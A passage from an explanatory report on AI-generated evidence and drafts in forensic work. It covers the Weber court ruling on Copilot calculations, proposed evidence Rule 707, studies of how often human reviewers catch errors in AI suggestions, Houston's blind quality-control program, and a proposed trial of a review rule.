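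### The expert who could not explain his figures

In court, the other side can question the witness, an opportunity the advisory group lacked. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust, an expert who had calculated the trust's alleged losses told a New York court that he had used Copilot to cross-check his figures. He could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it had produced its answer.

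The judge, Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, asked Copilot himself, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, but a calculation with fixed inputs should give the same result every time. The test did not show which figure, if any, was right. Finding out would have meant working through the fund's historical returns, which the expert could have done in a spreadsheet that anyone could inspect.

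In his October 2024 decision, Schopf declined to accept the AI-assisted calculations without evidence that they were reliable. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing, in which a New York court asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. Experts who keep the prompt and output, as some laboratory checklists advise, can show what they did, but they still need a second method to show that the answer is correct.

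### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The federal courts have considered a general rule to prevent this. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would be subject to Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

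The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. It is not in force. On the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, after the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress has had time to object.

Supporters argue that courts should not apply an easier test to a machine's conclusion than to a person's, especially since nobody can cross-examine the machine. A judge applying the rule would have to consider the data behind a system and whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances. Critics, including the Department of Justice, consider the existing rules sufficient. Some also fear the rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert, leaving the judge to assess a complicated system without help. The exemption for simple instruments could cause further disputes,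 because many ordinary devices now contain complex software.

In a case like *Weber*, the rule would be useful only if the party offered Copilot's answer by itself, because Rule 702 already applies once an expert adopts the answer. It would do even less about Draft One, because an officer who signs the narrative presents it as her own account. Federal evidence rules also mostly do not govern arrest warrants or preliminary hearings, and they do not bind state courts. A commissioner in Fenzel's position would still have to decide from a signed narrative whether to hold someone, without knowing who or what had written it.

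## How well human reviewers catch errors

A signature shows who accepted a report, but not whether that person would have noticed a mistake in it. Researchers have tested this by giving people wrong suggestions or flawed drafts and counting the errors they catch. Most of the experiments with usable numbers come from medicine, and their results vary widely. In one, human reviewers removed almost nine in ten serious errors. In another, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer only a fifth of the time when the computer's suggestion was wrong.

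### Fifty-three examiners and one evidence file

In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror published the first experiment designed to test both bias and consistency among digital forensic examiners. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, they gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, which contained emails, documents, chats and browsing data from an ordinary work computer. All the examiners knew that somebody had leaked confidential information, and the control group knew nothing more. Each of the other three groups also received background information that pointed strongly to the suspect's guilt (a confession), weakly to guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute) or to innocence.

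The researchers chose 11 traces in the file and checked which of them each examiner reported. Bastian says in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that finding them took only basic skills. Nobody found all 11. About two-thirds of the examiners found five to eight, and 26% found four or fewer.

The group that expected innocence found the fewest traces, and the group with the weak hint of guilt found significantly more. Examiners who knew of a confession found about as many as the control group, so a stronger hint of guilt did not always lead examiners to find more traces. Perhaps an ambiguous motive encourages an examiner to keep looking, while a confession makes the case seem finished.

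Examiners with identical background information also disagreed with one another. The group with the highest agreement scored 0.51 on which traces its members reported, on a scale where the researchers counted 0.80 or more as strong agreement and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and what to conclude. Agreement among the people who labeled claims in the Android study was 81%, or roughly 0.58 on a similar scale after allowing for chance.

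Epstein therefore overstates his case when he says that nobody has tested how completely human examiners find the relevant data, though the experiment supports his view that two examiners would return different results. The experiment also shows that an independent search can fail to catch omissions, since these examiners missed traces that were not hard to find.

An AI draft may also act as background information. A summary that opens with "no sign of compromise" resembles the hint of innocence in Sunde and Dror's experiment, and could lead a reviewer to search less thoroughly. This is an inference, because they did not test AI text. Their groups had only about 13 people each, everyone worked on a single file, and nobody could consult a colleague. The experiment can't show how many of the missed traces a second examiner would have found in a technical review.

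### Analysts working with a language model

Kramer and colleagues, who favored human involvement over full automation, studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, according to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Working with the model could reduce the analysts' effort and make summaries more readable and consistent. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that experts preferred the AI-assisted summaries in most cases, although more than half needed factual corrections. Corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed, so calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many were missed.

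*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people did better overall on cybersecurity tasks when they worked with a language model. But some gave up a correct first answer because the model was confidently wrong, and others ignored correct advice because it sounded hesitant or unclear. So an examiner who reads "high confidence" beside a finding, as in the Mimikatz example, should treat those words as part of the draft, not as information about the evidence.

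More encouragingly, people in the same experiment who started with the model did better on later tasks without it, which suggests that they had learned something. A junior analyst might benefit from working with a model on practice cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners' views, identifies over-reliance as a central concern. It also describes analysts who are already tired and overloaded from checking false alarms by hand. These opinions are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't provide an error rate.

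### Catch rates from medicine

The clearest measurement comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The researchers showed a suggested rating beside each image and said it came from a new AI product, but they had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

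| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Most of the radiologists went along with the wrong suggestion even though they had the mammogram in front of them the whole time. In forensic terms, they had opened the artifact. This is a serious problem for any rule that treats opening the source as proof that the reviewer checked the output against it.

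The result applies to some forensic errors more than others. Examiners should do much better than these radiologists at catching invented rows and altered times if they check the log, because a row either has the time 02:14 or does not, while rating a mammogram takes judgment. Deciding whether an Amcache entry shows that a program ran is more like rating a mammogram, because a reviewer can see the record and still accept the wrong interpretation of it.

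The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is another reason to link a finding to the exact row and not only to a tool run.

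Reviewers did far better with dictated text. In a study cited by *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The closest forensic equivalent is a police report drafted from a body-camera transcript, where many errors are misheard or missing words. *For the record* warns that omissions may still be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

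### Explanations, citations and first judgments

*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether a language model's analysis of a case helps people catch an AI system's errors. The two tasks were predicting people's incomes and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants received the AI system's prediction, and some also received the analysis. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong predictions that participants adopted. In a task with two possible answers, the catch rate is one minus overreliance. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance, whether participants saw it in sequence or all at once.

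*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found no benefit from seeing a model's reasoning. Physicians diagnosed a case, then tried again after seeing a model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 46 and a 95% confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900. An unchanged answer isn't always a mistake, since the physician may have been right the first time.

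Citations are still useful despite these results, because they lead to records that the model did not write. But a citation can reassure a reviewer who never opens it. The arrests that Detroit police made despite printed warnings suggest that warnings and checklists have the same weakness.

Changing the order of work may help more. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) cite research in which people reached different decisions from the same information because they received it in a different order. They propose starting with the evidence itself and adding other information in a planned sequence. An examiner using an AI model would write down what the artifact shows before reading the model's draft.

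Recording a first judgment lets a reviewer see what changed later, but it doesn't prevent mistaken changes. People in the cybersecurity experiment abandoned correct first answers. Suppose Alice writes that a file named mimikatz.exe was present, reads the model's draft, and changes her finding to say that the attacker ran it. A technical reviewer can then ask her which artifact led her to change it. If she can point only to the draft, she has to remove the change.

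To do this for every sentence, reviewers would have to carry out the whole analysis by hand before reading the AI version, which would leave little reason to have a draft. A laboratory could reserve it for findings that name a person, say that someone did something, or clear a device.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how review affects the finished report:

errors that reach the reader = claims × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

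If 28% of the claims in a 200-claim draft are faulty, the rate of unsupported or contradicted claims in the Android study, the draft contains 56 errors. A reviewer who finds and deletes 90% of them removes about 50 claims. The signed report then has about 150 claims, of which about six, or almost 4%, are still faulty.

The 90% catch rate is an assumption. The next table uses the same draft and changes only that rate. The medical figures are meant to illustrate how much the result depends on it, since nobody has established that forensic examiners perform like radiologists or like clinicians correcting dictation.

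| Catch rate | Basis | Errors left out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumption | 6 |
| 88% | Reduction in serious errors in speech-recognition notes | 7 |
| 45% | A 90% check, with time for only half the claims | 31 |
| 46% | Very experienced radiologists shown a wrong suggestion | 31 |
| 20% | Inexperienced radiologists shown a wrong suggestion | 45 |

Time pressure can be as harmful as automation bias. If a proper check takes three minutes, 200 claims take ten hours. A reviewer with five hours could check 100 claims properly and accept the rest unchecked, which would leave 31 errors if the faulty claims were evenly spread. She could also spend 90 seconds on each claim, but might then confirm that the cited rows exist without working out what they mean.

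Many response teams are already short of time. Mathias Fuchs writes in his SANS paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) that large organizations can face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, about one every 29 seconds. He cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams could not keep up.

A high average catch rate can also hide a low catch rate for the most serious errors. Suppose 40 of the 56 errors are invented facts, of which the reviewer catches 98%, and 16 are overstated conclusions, of which she catches 70%. She still catches 90% overall and misses about six errors, but about five of those are overstated conclusions, such as "Jane Morris logged in", which can get somebody fired.

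A second reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the first reviewer's 90%, because the six that remain are ones a careful person has already missed. If she caught 30% of them, about four would be left, compared with fewer than one if she caught 90%. She may also do worse if she sees her colleague's approval first, as the Michigan supervisor did with the match to Robert Williams.

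A better model may reduce errors more than a stricter review. If only 2% of the claims in a draft were faulty, a reviewer who caught half of them would leave two errors, fewer than a reviewer who caught 90% of the errors in the original draft. But a reviewer who rarely finds anything wrong may stop looking closely, so a laboratory can't assume the catch rate will stay the same when the model improves.

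The formula leaves out two kinds of mistake. The first is omissions, which the laboratory has to count separately because they are not claims in the draft. The second is deleting a true finding because the reviewer wrongly thinks the evidence does not support it, which makes the report look more careful but leaves it less complete.

### Blind quality control in Houston

A laboratory can't learn what share of errors its reviewers catch from signed reports, because the signature looks the same whether the reviewer removed every error or none. To measure that share, someone has to know the right answers in advance, and the reviewer must not know that she is being tested.

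Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has used blind quality control, in which mock cases with known answers go through the laboratory alongside real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The center's quality division, which is separate from the testing sections, invents a case, packages the items like police evidence and submits the request in the name of a real officer who has given permission. For digital forensics, the staff may buy a phone and use it normally for messages, calls and searches, so that they know what an examiner should find on it.

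Making the mock cases convincing was hard. Examiners recognized some early ones because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so the staff began writing more messily or with the wrong hand. Anyone who correctly identifies a mock case gets a Starbucks gift card, and anyone who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

By the end of 2018, the center had submitted 973 mock cases and completed 901, and examiners had recognized 51 of them as mock cases. The center rated all 901 results satisfactory. Digital forensics had joined late and accounted for only 12 of the submitted cases and 10 of the completed ones. Examiners recognized none of these.

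In one of those ten cases, an examiner manually extracted text messages from a phone and captured only part of them because of how they were formatted. An ordinary review could easily have missed the omission because, as in SWGDE's example of the deleted files, everything in the results could have been genuine. The center rewrote its procedure for manual extraction.

The center still counted that case as satisfactory, so its perfect score doesn't mean that every result was complete. The center's firearms results have a similar limitation. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 mock cases. But they called 40.3% of the comparisons with a known true answer inconclusive, which the center does not treat as an error. An inconclusive result can be correct, for example when a bullet is too damaged to compare.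 A laboratory that tests AI-assisted reports will have to decide beforehand when to accept "the records do not settle this" as a correct answer.

Blind tests matter because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more false positives and false negatives on test samples disguised as routine work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* adds that mock cases test the whole process, including packaging, storage and reporting, and can eventually give courts an error rate for a particular laboratory.

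In digital forensics, it could take a very long time for mock cases to establish that a section's failure rate is low. A section that failed one case in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (January 2026) shows a goal of about one mock case a month for the multimedia section, which handles audio and video as well as digital forensics. At that pace, it would take 25 years to complete 300 cases, roughly the number of consecutive passes needed to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

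The center spent only $378 on supplies for digital forensics mock cases in 2018, compared with $2,490 for that section's ordinary proficiency tests. Staff time costs more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time people. Small laboratories without a quality division would struggle to run such a program, and a lone examiner can't secretly test herself. Several agencies could pass a set of prepared phones among themselves.

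Houston's program inserts whole cases and does not plant errors in drafts. A laboratory would have to plant such errors to measure how well its examiners check AI output. Its quality staff could have a model draft a report about a prepared phone, then change a time, invent a row or delete a true finding. The changes must be plausible, unlike the spy squirrels in Axon's software. If examiners caught 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate would be 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 86%. A laboratory would learn more about its reviews from even this rough figure than from signed checklists.

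### A trial of the lead-only rule

None of these studies compares forensic reports written with and without a lead-only rule. The Houston study has no comparison group, and the medical experiments test how people respond to advice, not whether a workplace rule changes the finished document. A trial of such a rule would need at least four groups of examiners, all working on prepared devices with known contents.

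| Arm | When the examiner sees an AI draft | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Never | Write the report from the evidence. |
| Ordinary review | At the start | Correct the draft and sign it. |
| Lead-only rule | At the start | Open the cited artifact for each finding and record why it supports the finding before accepting it. |
| Lead-only rule, evidence first | After recording her own findings | Follow the same rule, and explain any change to her first findings. |

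All three AI arms should get the same draft, so that differences between them come from the rule, not the model. Every report should also go through the laboratory's normal technical review.

A forensic trial should give each prepared phone to all four arms, with different examiners in each, so that an easy phone cannot make one arm look better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment that is a good model for this. Researchers randomly assigned reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 to a conservative policy on language models (1,008 reviewers) or a permissive one (912 reviewers). They then compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

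The ICML researchers could randomize only reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, and they caution that these reviewers were not typical. A forensic trial would have the same problem if examiners who distrust AI could decline to take part, and those examiners may be the lab's most careful reviewers.

The researchers could adapt their planted errors from the categories in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested models instead of people. The errors it used in scientific manuscripts included altered numbers, claims stronger than the results and reversed conclusions. In a report on the jmorris case, the equivalents would be a login time changed from 02:14 to 04:12, the overstated claim "Jane Morris logged in", and a statement that the server had rejected the login. The researchers should also remove some true findings, such as the help desk's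 password reset, and check which reviewers restore them.

Some drafts should contain many errors and others very few. Examiners who find that a quarter of a draft is wrong will quickly become suspicious, so a trial using only bad drafts could overestimate how carefully people check good ones. The assessors should also look for the model's own mistakes, since planted ones may be easier or harder to notice.

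Assessors who don't know which arm a report came from would compare each signed report with the known contents of the device. They should count false and unsupported claims by type, missing facts, and true findings that an examiner wrongly removed. They should also record the total working time, including the technical review. If the lead-only arm produced better reports but took longer than writing without AI, a laboratory would have little reason to use the drafts.

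The trial would not need to be very large. Suppose ordinary review misses 20% of planted errors and the lead-only rule cuts this to 10%. If errors were independent, about 200 errors per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Errors in the same report are not independent, because a careless reviewer will miss several. With ten errors per report and a modest allowance for this dependence, each arm would need about 38 reports, or 152 across all four arms.

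At one mock case a month, Houston would need more than 12 years to do this alone, but ten laboratories could finish in about 15 months. They would have to tell their examiners beforehand that some cases in that period would be mock cases, but not which ones, and they would need a way to stop a mock report from reaching a prosecutor.

Incident-response teams could test how well their examiners catch errors by using copies of a compromised practice network, though the examiners would probably know it was an exercise. They should also vary the deadline, perhaps giving half the teams two days and the other half four hours, with someone playing a client who keeps calling to ask whether the attacker is still in the network.
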